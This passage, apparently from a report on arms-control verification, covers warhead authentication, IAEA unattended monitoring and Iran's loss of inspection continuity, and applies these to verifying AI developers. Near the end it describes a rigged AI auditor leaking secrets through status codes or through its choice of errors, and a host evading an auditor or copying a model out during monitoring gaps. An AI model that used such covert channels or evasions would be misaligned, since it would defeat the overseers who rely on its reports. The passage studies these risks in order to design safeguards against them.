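Misses like the fourth fake make cheating harder to catch in the marble game. Suppose the test overlooks a mismatched pair 10 per cent of the time. With one reference and one fake, a cheat then has a 55 per cent chance of surviving a round (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), and five rounds catch it 95 per cent of the time rather than 97. Philippe and colleagues also consider a host that offers nine fakes beside one genuine reference, with a matching preload for each. The host escapes if the inspector happens to put the reference's own detectors behind the reference, a one-in-ten chance, or if the test overlooks the mismatch. Its chance of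 escaping a single round is therefore 19 per cent. More rounds reduce that chance, but they cannot catch a fake that stops neutrons exactly as a warhead does.

A host might pass off reactor-grade plutonium as the more valuable weapons-grade kind, because fast neutrons barely distinguish isotopes of the same element. Glaser and Goldston propose adding a beam of slower neutrons, which distinguish the isotopes better. They simulated a plutonium sphere eight centimetres across with an N_max of 10,000, and compared plutonium containing 93.7 per cent plutonium-239 with plutonium containing 81.2 per cent.

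### Encrypting with a piece of metal

In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed a measurement that would respond to both a warhead's shape and its isotopes and protect the results without electronics or software.

A nucleus can absorb gamma rays of certain energies and then give off gamma rays of its own, which is called nuclear resonance fluorescence. The energies differ from isotope to isotope. In the MIT method, a beam of gamma rays passes through the warhead, which removes some of the rays at its own isotopes' energies. The rest hit a metal foil containing the same isotopes, and detectors shielded from the warhead record what the foil gives off. The host makes the foil and doesn't tell the inspector its thickness.

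In simplified form, the signal from one isotope is

signal = g(X) × e^(−μD),

where D is the thickness of the isotope in the warhead, μ is how strongly the isotope absorbs at that energy, and g(X) is a number that grows with the foil's thickness, X. A weak signal could mean a thick warhead or a thin foil. The inspector has one equation with two unknowns, but can still check that a reference warhead and a second warhead give the same signal with the same foil.

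Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) built a small version, described in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*. They used plates of depleted uranium between blocks of plastic to represent a warhead and its explosive, and made fakes by replacing half or all of the uranium with lead of the same mass per unit area. Each object took about an hour to measure. The alarm level was three standard deviations from the reference. The all-lead fakes differed from the reference by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, and the fake with half its uranium replaced differed by 4.6. The genuine object differed by 1.7 when measured again the next day, so it passed.

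Real warheads are much thicker and their important isotopes give weaker signals, so Vavrek and colleagues expected a realistic warhead to take orders of magnitude longer to measure on the same equipment. They estimated that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million could check one uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes per angle, and the hardest plutonium design they considered in about five hours.

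They also acknowledge that the method is not zero-knowledge. In the Princeton protocol the inspector can predict the result for a genuine item, but here the inspector sees a spectrum that depends on the warhead. Each isotope can produce several peaks, and each peak adds an equation, so with enough equations and some simplifying assumptions the inspector might be able to solve for D. To prevent this, extra plates of the warhead's materials, with a secret thickness ΔD, are placed in the beam. The inspector could then learn no more than the sum D + ΔD, an upper limit on what the warhead contains.

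Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, replaced the gamma rays with slow neutrons, which each isotope also absorbs at its own set of energies. Molybdenum and tungsten stood in for plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. The reference was a cylinder of 90 per cent molybdenum and 10 per cent tungsten, with a metal filter of secret composition behind it, and each measurement took about five minutes. Cylinders with 50 and 90 per cent tungsten failed the test. A box designed to match the cylinder from the front passed at first, but failed when the researchers turned both objects by 45 and 90 degrees. They changed the filter for each angle so that the inspector always had more unknowns than equations.

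Slow neutrons barely get through explosives. Engel and Danagoulian estimate that the explosive in one published Soviet design would cut the beam about a thousandfold. They therefore propose that the host take the warhead apart in a controlled room and put only the plutonium pit in the beam, which requires more chain of custody before the measurement.

The analogue barrier that Kowitt and colleagues built in 2026 adds a second layer of protection to this method. It counts neutrons in only two intervals, one where uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one where neither uranium isotope has a resonance. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness disguises these counts. Dividing the first count by the second gave 0.372 for the highly enriched plates and 0.482 for the depleted ones, a gap of six standard deviations. The circuit was steadier than the neutron source, whose output drifted by more than 15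 per cent in a single day, so the result rests on two days when the output was more stable. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tried the circuit on plutonium or on fakes with the right isotopes in the wrong shape.

Sandia's approach compares two objects at once and needs no beam, because plutonium gives off neutrons. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, report tests of a neutron imager with an anti-symmetric mask. In this design, the two objects sit on opposite sides of a detector while the mask turns around it. Wherever the mask lets neutrons through from one object, it blocks those from the matching part of the other, so two identical objects give a steady count. The tests included pairs that should match and pairs that should not. The host has no preload to prepare or protect. However,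 Vavrek and colleagues had pointed out that an earlier mask-based Sandia design had not been shown to resist a fake with a similar shape and neutron output.

### What can still leak

In 2014 a panel at Sandia examined the Princeton protocol for weaknesses and found no way to do without a trusted reference warhead (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*). The protocol shows only that the items are alike, so a row of empty containers would pass. The initialisation problem therefore remains, and in one respect it is worse than in earlier template systems, which could measure the reference once and store the measurement securely. The Princeton protocol needs the reference warhead itself at every inspection, with an unbroken chain of custody.

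An honest host can also reveal secrets by accident. If the warhead sits slightly to one side of where the host assumed, the preload and the radiograph do not line up, and every internal boundary shows up as an edge with too many bubbles on one side and too few on the other. A misalignment too small to see in one inspection can become visible over many. For example, 10 extra counts at one position are undetectable in a single reading with a spread of 71, but the average of 800 readings has an error of only 71 / √800, or 2.5, so the 10 counts stand out by four standard deviations. If the beam fails to switch on, the inspector reads the preload, which is a complete negative of the radiograph.

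The panel also expected inspectors to demand proof that the system rejects fakes. Each such demonstration would leave part of the preload uncancelled and so reveal something about the real warhead.

Some of this can be fixed. The statistical test needs only the set of counts, so the host could shuffle the detectors before anyone reads them. The inspector would then learn that something was wrong but not where. Glaser and Goldston also suggest letting the host check the detectors for stray information before releasing them. The parties would first photograph the detectors and leave the film undeveloped, so that the host could not change the counts unnoticed. A host could still refuse to release a bad result. The panel warns that a right to withhold results would undo much of what the inspector gains from choosing at random, and the two sides would again be arguing about a red light.

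The panel was more impressed by the random choice than by the neutron physics. Random choice works with any detector and gives the inspector some confidence even in equipment the host owns. Bubble detectors are simple enough that the host and inspector can also exchange roles. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* proposes that the inspector make the detectors and record how each one scatters laser light from many angles, as a fingerprint. The host can cut open a random selection to look for anything harmful, and the inspector can later check the fingerprints to make sure nobody has swapped a detector.

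No inspector has used any of these systems on a warhead under a treaty. Vavrek and colleagues said that weapons laboratories would have to assess any such protocol with real materials and classified shapes, which universities cannot obtain.

### Proofs about a calculation

An AI developer's files are easier to compare than warheads, because comparing hashes involves no measurement noise or physical alignment. But inspectors also want to know what a host did with a model, which they cannot learn from the model's hash. Cryptographic proofs can show that someone carried out a particular calculation without revealing the numbers in it.

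An example that Marleau and colleagues give works like the marble game. Peggy claims that she can take square roots in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by some number N. When N has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to do this without knowing N's prime factors, which are Peggy's secret. With N = 77, the exchange might go as follows:

1. Victor picks 9, squares it to get 81, and sends Peggy the remainder, 4.
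2. Peggy picks a random number, 10. She sends back the remainder of its square, 23, and the remainder of 4 × 23, which is 15.
3. Victor asks for the square root of one of the two.
4. If he asks about 23, Peggy answers 10. If he asks about 15, she multiplies 10 by her own square root of 4, which is 2, and answers 20. Victor checks that 20² = 400 leaves a remainder of 15.

Someone who couldn't take square roots could prepare an answer to one of the questions but not both, so each round exposes a cheat half the time. The random 10 protects Peggy, because without it she would have to tell Victor that her root of 4 is 2. Victor's own root is 9, and 9 − 2 = 7, which is one of the secret factors of 77.

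Cryptographers can extend this kind of proof to every step of a computer program. In general, the host proves that it knows some secret w for which

C(x, w) = y,

where C is a public calculation, x is its input and y is its output. For an AI model, C is the model's architecture (the sequence of operations it performs), w is its weights, x is a prompt and y is a reply. The inspector learns that a model with those weights produced that reply, and learns nothing else about the weights. Techniques for some image-recognition networks hide the architecture as well and give away only roughly how large the network is.

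The prompt and reply can stay secret too, if the proof refers to their hashes. The host would mix a secret random number into each hash so that the inspector couldn't identify a short prompt by hashing guesses and looking for a match. Combined with the network taps, such a proof would show that a recorded reply came from the declared model. Nobody would need to rerun the model in a sealed room, and none of the inspector's devices would handle the host's data. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, or Intel's or Nvidia's, because a false proof fails its mathematical check whichever machine produced it.

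Marleau and colleagues point out that proofs about warheads and proofs about computer programs differ in who they can convince. The transcript of a zero-knowledge exchange between two people proves nothing to a third, because the two could have made it up together. This is a problem for an American-Russian inspection, since other governments would want to know that it was not staged. Proofs about computer programs can avoid the problem if a hash calculation supplies the random questions in place of Victor, because anyone can then check the finished proof.

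### What the proofs cost

Proving a calculation takes far more work than doing it. zkLLM, a proof system for language models published in 2024, needed about 803 seconds on one GPU (the type of chip that runs AI models) to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. A single pass can check a whole exchange, prompt and reply together, so one GPU could produce proofs for about 108 exchanges a day.

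A large AI company might answer 17 billion requests a day on 200,000 GPUs. It could not prove every answer, but it could prove a random sample. A hundred GPUs, or 0.05 per cent of the total, would produce about 10,800 proofs a day. By the sampling rule for clean checks, a day with no failed proofs would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.028 per cent of the records were false. That could still be nearly five million replies.

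Today's leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Estimates from 2026 are based on the assumption that the computation needed for a proof grows with the square root of the model's size, as zkLLM's own measurements suggest. A model 100 times larger would then take ten times as much computation to check, but nobody has measured this at that scale. The table shows how many GPUs would give the same daily assurance under that assumption and under a more pessimistic one.

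| Model | Time for one proof on one GPU | GPUs for 10,800 proofs a day | Share of a 200,000-GPU fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, as measured | 13 minutes | 100 | 0.05% |
| 1.3 trillion, if cost grows with the square root of size | 2.2 hours | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1.3 trillion, if cost grows in proportion to size | 22 hours | 10,000 | 5% |

An overhead of half a per cent would be acceptable for a serious agreement, but 5 per cent might not be. Researchers have continued to reduce the overhead. As of 2026, however, the designers of the network taps still treat proofs as a fallback, and would rerun records in a sealed room until proofs become practical.

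### Proof without judgement

A proof can cover only a calculation that someone has written out exactly. It can show that a reply came from the declared model, or that the model scored below 20 per cent on the agreed test. Nobody can write an exact calculation for whether a reply would help someone build a weapon, so a proof can't cover that. A proof that a reply came from the declared model would be equally valid whether the reply was a cooking recipe or instructions for making a nerve agent.

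The calculation C could be an AI auditor, this time with public weights. The parties would agree on the model and the prompt. The host would run the auditor on its secret record, on its own computers, and prove that the answer was "complies". The inspector would see the hash of the record, the verdict and the proof. This would remove much of the dispute over who last had private access to the machine, since it would no longer matter whose machine it was.

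Checking 10,000 records a day in this way with a 13-billion-parameter auditor would take about 93 GPUs at zkLLM's speed, if each record fits into one pass. A more capable auditor would need more GPUs, as the table shows. An auditor that explores a host's files, like the one in Rowstron's experiment, makes many passes for each question, and every pass would need a proof.

Another approach keeps the auditor from reading the secret. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer without decrypting them. Turturica and Iancu (2023), in *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, applied it to simulated gamma-ray measurements like those of the MIT group. Their neural network estimates how similar a second item is to a reference warhead. The simulated fakes included warheads with reactor-grade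 plutonium or uranium in place of weapons-grade plutonium.

The full network was right 93.8 per cent of the time on unencrypted data. It was too large for the encryption software, which could handle only numbers of up to seven bits, so Turturica and Iancu made a much smaller version that looked at a single point on the warhead. On 34 test samples, the smaller version was right every time with unencrypted data, but encryption adds noise, which reduced its accuracy to 93.4 per cent. Without repeated checks, one error in 15 would be too many for a treaty. The encrypted calculation was so slow that they ran it only on those samples, and a language model that reads code is many orders of magnitude larger than their network.

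An auditor therefore still has to see the secret in readable form to answer questions that need judgement, whether it runs on the host's computers with a proof or inside a protected machine. The proof can replace the processor's signature as evidence that the agreed auditor ran on the agreed record. It does not change the auditor's error rate, so if the host found a disguise that the auditor misses, the proof of its wrong verdict would still be valid.

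## Equipment that runs while no inspector is present

A warhead measurement takes minutes or hours, and inspectors can stay near the machine until it finishes. Civil nuclear plants handle uranium and plutonium all year, and the IAEA has too few inspectors to station one at each plant. The IAEA's summary for 2023 lists 14,302 days of fieldwork and 1,367 facilities and other locations, an average of about ten days each. Equipment has to do the monitoring for the rest of the year. An AI auditor that checked a developer's records every day would also run mostly unattended, so its designers can learn more about daily operation from the IAEA's routine work than from the warhead experiments.

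### Cameras, seals and sensors

In 2023 the IAEA maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras, used 1,056 systems that measure nuclear material without taking samples, and verified 26,000 seals. It received data remotely from 165 facilities, about 12 per cent of the total. Routine remote monitoring began in 1997, and the number of connected systems grew from 6 in 1999 to 233 in 2010, according to its 2011 handbook, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*. The agency weighs costs and benefits before connecting a site, and connecting some power reactors may not be worth the expense.

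The cameras take still pictures, which use less battery power than film and are easier to analyse (IAEA *Bulletin*, 2016). The interval between pictures must be much shorter than the minimum time anyone would need to remove the item. A move must also appear in at least two pictures so that inspectors can tell which way the item went. If moving a cask of used fuel takes 30 minutes, for example, the camera has to take a picture at least every 15 minutes. Electronics inside the camera housing sign and encrypt each picture and store a copy in case the line to Vienna fails.

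A signature proves which camera took a picture, but someone could still hold a photograph of an undisturbed storage pond in front of the lens. In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser range finder to detect this trick. A power cut can also leave a working camera in darkness, so the agency uses back-up battery lamps and software that scans for black pictures.

The electronic seal in the handbook is a loop of optical fibre that runs through a lid or a door. It sends a pulse of light round the loop about eight times a second and records the time of every opening. A fine wire foil lines its housing to detect drilling. If anyone breaks in, the seal erases the cryptographic keys that prove its identity. A separate battery, which lasts about ten years, keeps enough power in reserve for this. By mid-2025 a newer model had started to replace the seal at eight facilities in four countries, according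 to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

Other sensors measure radiation, temperature, pressure or flow. At some enrichment plants, a detector on a pipe counts the gamma rays from uranium-235, while other instruments work out how much gas the pipe contains. Together the two measurements give the enrichment, the share of uranium-235. The monitor sends the inspectorate in Vienna a status message twice a day, and an alarm if it has a fault or can't confirm that the uranium is low-enriched. The inspectorate receives only a "go" or "no go" result for the enrichment. Civil inspectors have therefore used something close to an information barrier for years, though the secret it protects is much less sensitive than a warhead design.

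Unattended equipment also has to survive power cuts. One camera system in the handbook can run for about 48 hours without outside power, and a portable model for up to 100 days. Where inspectors can't easily reach the material, the IAEA often uses two devices that cannot fail or be defeated in the same way, such as a seal and a camera. The agency reported availability of more than 99.9 per cent for its cameras, electronic seals and measuring systems in the year to June 2025. This figure compares the number of failures with the number of uses, so an hour-long failure counts the same as a month-long one.

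### From the laboratory to the inspector's conclusion

CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, change their fuel while they are running. Used fuel leaves the reactor in small bundles throughout the year, and an inspector would have to live at the plant to see them all. The IAEA installs a bundle counter instead, which goes through these stages:

1. An independent body looks for weaknesses in the design, so that engineers can correct them.
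2. Engineers in Vienna run the finished system on simulated signals for at least 90 days, about as long as it will have to work between visits. It must get through the whole period without a failure.
3. Technicians place gamma-ray detectors along the route the bundles take. The computer and its back-up battery go into a cabinet that shows signs of tampering, and seals protect the equipment and its signals.
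4. The counter records each bundle and the direction it moves in, even when two travel together. If the site has remote monitoring, the data centre in Vienna collects reports on the equipment's condition every night, and technicians can often correct a fault without travelling.
5. Inspectors visit to check the seals and service the equipment. At sites without remote monitoring they also collect the data.
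6. Software compares the record with the operator's declaration. An inspector examines any movement that does not fit.
7. Analysts responsible for the country combine the result with accounting reports, samples, satellite images and other evidence. Committees review their evaluation before the IAEA reaches its yearly conclusion about the country.

A trained model already does some of the sorting in step 6. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning analysis of surveillance pictures at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency reports that this saves inspectors substantial time. It makes sense to approve the software one facility at a time, because a model that recognises a cask in one pond may miss one in different lighting. The model's misses matter more than its false alarms, because inspectors still judge the events it selects but have less reason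 to look at the pictures it passes over.

### Sharing equipment at Rokkasho

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan shows why the IAEA sometimes has to share equipment with the operator. The plant is designed to separate plutonium from 800 tonnes of used reactor fuel a year, which would yield about 8 tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. A full year's output would be about a thousand times that amount.

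At this scale, inspectors cannot rule out diversion just by measuring everything that enters and leaves the plant. The handbook describes a counter for plutonium canisters with an uncertainty of less than 0.85 per cent. An error of that size in the same direction all year could conceal the loss of 68 kilograms of plutonium, more than eight significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also need to know where the material went between measurements. Much of it moves through heavily shielded cells and sealed boxes that nobody can enter while the plant is running, and there is little room to duplicate every instrument.

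A network of 142 fixed neutron detectors maps the neutrons in the plant's plutonium powder area, so any change in the amount of plutonium shows up almost immediately. The operator owns the network, and the inspectorate also uses it, with extra authentication measures to validate the results. For plutonium in solution, the IAEA connects its own pressure and temperature sensors to the measuring tubes that already run into the tanks. Its software uses the volume, density and temperature to check whether the process is following the declared operation. The optical splitters in the network taps for AI data centres work on the same principle.

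The IAEA and Japan also share a laboratory at Rokkasho, where they analyse samples without sending them abroad. At the plutonium fuel factory under construction next door, the agency plans to rely heavily on unattended equipment that sends its data out. Inspectors are already checking the building against its design, because they can examine pipes and cables much more easily before the builders close the walls.

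Shared equipment could let the operator influence the IAEA's conclusions, so the agency takes several precautions. Its newer cameras keep the keys and other sensitive parts in an electronically sealed core, so other people can replace the rest of the camera without being able to forge a picture. Plant staff may attach an electronic seal, provided that IAEA inspectors verify it before anyone removes it. The agency generally doesn't give individual states detailed data from its own equipment. The head of its safeguards department can approve exceptions case by case, but they must not compromise the agency's ability to reach independent conclusions.

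Under an automated system that the IAEA introduced in 2009, the operator or the national authority first submits an encrypted declaration. The system releases the agency's data for that facility only after checking that the declaration is valid. An operator who saw the data first could write a declaration to match it and learn which movements the equipment had missed.

### The gap in Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent. The following January, the IAEA installed an online enrichment monitor at the Natanz plant. The monitor continuously measured the enrichment of the gas in the pipes, so inspectors no longer had to wait for laboratory results to know whether Iran was keeping to the limit. Cameras also covered the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

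The United States left the agreement in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency the data from this extra monitoring. Under a temporary arrangement the cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings. In June 2022 Iran removed the equipment, including 27 cameras and the enrichment monitor. More than 40 cameras required by Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement stayed in place. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* reported that Iran later let the agency put some cameras back. Those cameras can't show how many centrifuges a workshop made while they were gone.

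Specialists call this a loss of continuity of knowledge, meaning that inspectors can no longer vouch for what they verified earlier. A worse loss followed in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. By the end of that month, the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2025). The director general told the agency's board that they had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November (IAEA, 2025). In June 2026 he told the board that the agency had again stopped all fieldwork in Iran that February (IAEA, 2026).

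Inspectors have since returned to the Bushehr power plant. It was the only place they inspected in the quarter before the board's November meeting, according to Murphy's Reuters report *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The bombed sites remain closed to them. In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

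The IAEA's figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium is still 440.9 kilograms, enriched to up to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. The director general, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, and by late November 2026 inspectors had missed about 17.

If the inspectors went back tomorrow and found 400 kilograms, they could weigh it and measure its enrichment, but they couldn't tell whether the missing 40.9 kilograms, nearly a bomb's worth, lay under rubble or had left a year earlier. If they found all 440.9 kilograms, they would have accounted for that stock, but Iran might have enriched more elsewhere in the meantime. New measurements would establish a new starting point, but they wouldn't show what happened in the months the inspectors missed.

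The recordings that Iran kept from 2021 are a different case, because the agency could have checked the signatures and reviewed the pictures late if Iran had handed them over intact. Inspectors can make up for a break in transmission if the equipment keeps recording and the record survives, but they can't recover what the equipment never recorded.

The IAEA credits its cameras, sensors and remote connections with a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where war kept inspectors away from some sites. Ukraine wanted the monitoring to continue, however, and tamper-proof equipment cannot make up for a host country's refusal to cooperate.

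### What the monitors do not cover

A monitor records only what happens within its range. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors at Tuwaitha, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings on the same site. More cameras at the reactors would not have exposed the programme.

The IAEA's yearly conclusions reflect this limit. For 2023 it concluded that all nuclear material in 74 countries remained in peaceful activities. For another 107 countries it concluded only that the declared material remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA draws the stronger conclusion only if a country has an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, and if its assessment finds no sign of undeclared activity.

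Inspectors may know little about a plant even after a state declares it. Iran told the IAEA in June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, and it told member states in November 2026 that it was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

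Inside a declared plant, the IAEA also monitors routes that nobody is supposed to use. At CANDU reactors, a yes-or-no monitor detects used fuel leaving through access ports outside the normal path. For a whole country, IAEA analysts list the ways the state could obtain material for a bomb, including through undeclared plants, and estimate whether each would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. Shorter paths and more sensitive materials get more inspection. To look for undeclared steps, the IAEA uses short-notice visits, environmental samples, satellite images, and trade and open-source information. In 2023 it collected 600 environmental samples and acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images.

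The AI counterpart of a hidden enrichment plant is computation outside the monitored system, in an undeclared data centre, on rented machines abroad, or on chips removed from a declared site. Once a state has the chips, these paths can take very little time. European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could reach that threshold in under 12 days at full speed. Realistic training would take a few times longer but still fall well inside the IAEA's shortest category of path length. Inspectors would have more time to find the chips on their way to the site than to catch the training run, so records of who makes, buys and scraps chips matter more than sensors at the declared data centres.

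Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a broader monitoring network that would draw on data about electricity grids, semiconductor exports and cloud use, as well as voluntary company reports. Their treaty review also found that standing institutions use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. They cite the IAEA's cameras and seals, and the 337 stations and laboratories that monitor for nuclear tests. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union posted people outside each other's missile factories.

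The ratio reflects how often treaties include the provision, so it does not measure how much equipment anyone used or how well it worked. Institutions also tend to inspect civil industry, where there is more to monitor continuously and less to hide. An AI agreement between two rivals would not gain reliable monitoring just by creating a secretariat. But an institution can spread the cost of a data centre, technicians and review software over many hosts, which two states inspecting each other cannot do.

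The same review shows one advantage of bilateral treaties in finding undeclared activity. All ten clauses that forbid interference with a state's own means of surveillance, such as satellites, were in bilateral treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that a multilateral AI treaty should protect such surveillance too. That would let states keep looking for unusual power use and chip shipments without asking the host's permission.

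Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries and looked for an AI version of each. She judged how hard each would be to build, whether it needs international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could exist. Three examples received different ratings:

| IAEA tool | Proposed AI version | Feasibility |
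|---|---|---|
| Database of open-source information | Public database of model releases, research papers, patents, chip shipments and similar material | High |
| Voluntary reporting beyond legal obligations | Developers publish more about incidents, outside audits and safety tests | Medium |
| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

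Krawec rates the database highest because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. The IAEA's version collects new items twice a day, and software ranks them by likely relevance before analysts confirm or discard them. An AI version would be cheap and worth having, though a state hiding a data centre will publish as little as it can. Krawec rates the hardware list lowest because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. But an unattended auditor depends on that list more than on the other two, because an inspector who doesn't know what hardware a site contains can't tell whether the monitors cover it.

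Krawec thinks the IAEA works because it compares what states report, what inspectors collect and what others publish. An AI auditor's verdicts belong to the second category, and someone has to compare them with the other two.

### Running an AI auditor for months

An AI auditor that runs continuously would need state-of-health messages like the IAEA's, but a message that the power is on and the hashes match would miss one of the most likely problems. Like a camera in the dark, the auditor could work perfectly but receive incomplete records. A network tap that separately counts the traffic entering and leaving the data centre would help expose this. If the tap counts ten million replies in a day and the auditor receives records of only eight million, the inspector has a reason to ask questions.

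The second problem is that the auditor may receive every record but judge them badly, perhaps because the host has changed the format of its logs. The inspector could guard against this by mixing in test records with known answers, encrypted so that the host can't pick them out before they reach the protected machine. Suppose the test records include 100 violations a day, and the auditor normally misses about 20 of them, with a standard deviation of about 4. A day with 30 misses would be suspicious, and four such days in a row would total 120 misses against an expected 80, which is five standard deviations too high.

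The messages could leak secrets. If the machine can send one of four codes twice a day, a rigged auditor could leak 4 bits a day, enough to reveal a 256-bit encryption key in 64 days. Simple fixed code should therefore generate the messages on a fixed schedule, without access to the host's records. Test scores could also leak secrets, because a rigged model could encode information in its choice of which records to get wrong, so the machine should release only a total score, and less often than it sends messages.

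The parties also need to agree how long a gap in monitoring they can accept. The IAEA's rule for cameras is that the interval between images must be much shorter than the fastest possible removal of material. The rule works for AI too, but the acceptable gap depends on what the inspector wants to prevent. The table assumes a data centre with 100,000 chips, each running at its full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and one outside link that carries 100 billion bits a second.

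| Length of gap | Possible unrecorded computation | Share of 10²⁵ operations | Data that could leave on one link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.06% | 0.75 terabytes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10²³ | 3.6% | 45 terabytes |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 86% | 1,080 terabytes |

A host could copy out a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds, so an agreement meant to stop undeclared transfers can allow almost no gap in recording. The safest rule is to close the outside link automatically whenever the tap stops recording, which also gives the host a strong reason to keep the tap working. An agreement that only limits training can allow a one-hour gap, provided the parties add the gaps together. A developer can save a training run and resume it later, so 28 separate one-hour gaps would allow enough computation to reach the threshold.

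Closing the link does not stop the chips inside from computing, so the inspector needs a second device to detect that activity. It should be of a different kind, following the IAEA's principle that one fault or one trick should not defeat both devices. An electricity meter would work, because 100,000 AI chips at full load draw on the order of 100 megawatts and an idle cluster draws much less. If the auditor failed for a day and the meter showed the site nearly idle, the inspector could set a low upper limit on how much computing the host had done. The meter can't replace the lost record, and it helps only if it was already running when the auditor failed.

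The rules should also distinguish lost transmission from lost recording. If transmission fails, the auditor should keep working and store its signed verdicts until the connection is restored. For recording failures, the parties should agree in advance on a repair deadline and a consequence, such as a fresh inventory of the hardware and models on site.

People would still have to reach the conclusion, as they do at the IAEA, though an AI auditor could do more of the sorting. Reviewers should examine both the auditor's alarms and a random sample of days without any, and cleared staff should read the underlying records for those days where the agreement allows. Otherwise, if alarms gradually became less frequent, reviewers could not tell whether the auditor's judgement had declined or the host had started to behave better.

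## Why hosts accept or refuse the equipment

Monitoring equipment stands on the host's property, so it works only as long as the host allows it, as Iran showed when it removed the IAEA's extra cameras. A host deciding whether to admit a machine must weigh the risk that it will reveal secrets, break safety rules or interrupt work, as well as who will pay for it and the loss of some control over the site. The host will also want to know whether it can inspect the other side in return.

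### Secrets, safety and working hours

Britain and the United States have tested verification instruments on real warheads since April 2001. A 1958 agreement lets them exchange nuclear weapons secrets, so any secret an instrument leaks reaches only people already allowed to see it. The two governments described the first 15 years of this work in a joint report from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for warheads.

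Even these hosts were cautious. In 2002 Britain let an American team visit its weapons plant at Burghfield and talk to briefed staff. Minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust during the early negotiations, but the staff gave away nothing sensitive. When the United States opened its Pantex plant for a similar visit in 2006, it scripted answers so that it could review them beforehand. The visitors at first wondered whether they were talking to real plant workers. The two governments concluded that Pantex could not have given the same access to people without clearance. In a 2008 exercise at Burghfield, a physicist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did the information barrier's job by hand, which no host would allow a rival's physicist to do.

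Safety rules can exclude some of the most informative methods, which fire neutrons or other radiation into an object and measure what comes out. The National Nuclear Security Administration reports that these methods are especially useful for shielded material, but they need protective walls and areas closed to people. Weapons plants in both countries therefore allow them only in limited cases. The plants also limit how many inspectors, escorts and technicians may be in a building, and inspections must fit opening hours and available staff.

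An AI developer has to protect service to its customers rather than explosives. If an agreement closed a data centre's outside link whenever the monitoring tap stopped recording, each tap failure would cut those customers off. The developer would probably resist that rule more than the tap itself, and might insist on a backup tap.

### A quarrel between allies

*Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes a whole inspection that the United States and Britain rehearsed in 2010 and 2011. The United States played Tachonia, which sent the monitors, and Britain played Avalonia, which was giving up a warhead. The teams spent about 18 months negotiating an agreement, the equipment and the procedures. In November 2011 they carried out the dismantlement at Burghfield, using a realistic mock-up with real nuclear material and imitation explosives.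 Cameras, seals, tamper-indicating panels and radiation detectors surrounded the work area so that the monitors could account for everything that went in or out.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes Hauck and Russell's account of how the host and monitoring teams clashed over authentication. The monitors did not expect to explain why they wanted a particular test or why they thought a device should or should not be used. The hosts expected an equal say, partly because a badly handled test could make an honest country fail verification. The monitors found the hosts' questions intrusive and controlling. When the monitors rebuffed them, the hosts began to doubt that the monitors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

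Both the inspectors and the host had reasonable arguments. Inspectors who explain a test reveal what kinds of tampering they suspect, and therefore which kinds they haven't thought of. But a host that gets no explanation can't tell a careful inspector from one looking for an excuse to reject the result. Rivals would probably argue more, since these teams came from allies that share nuclear secrets and neither country's arsenal depended on the outcome.

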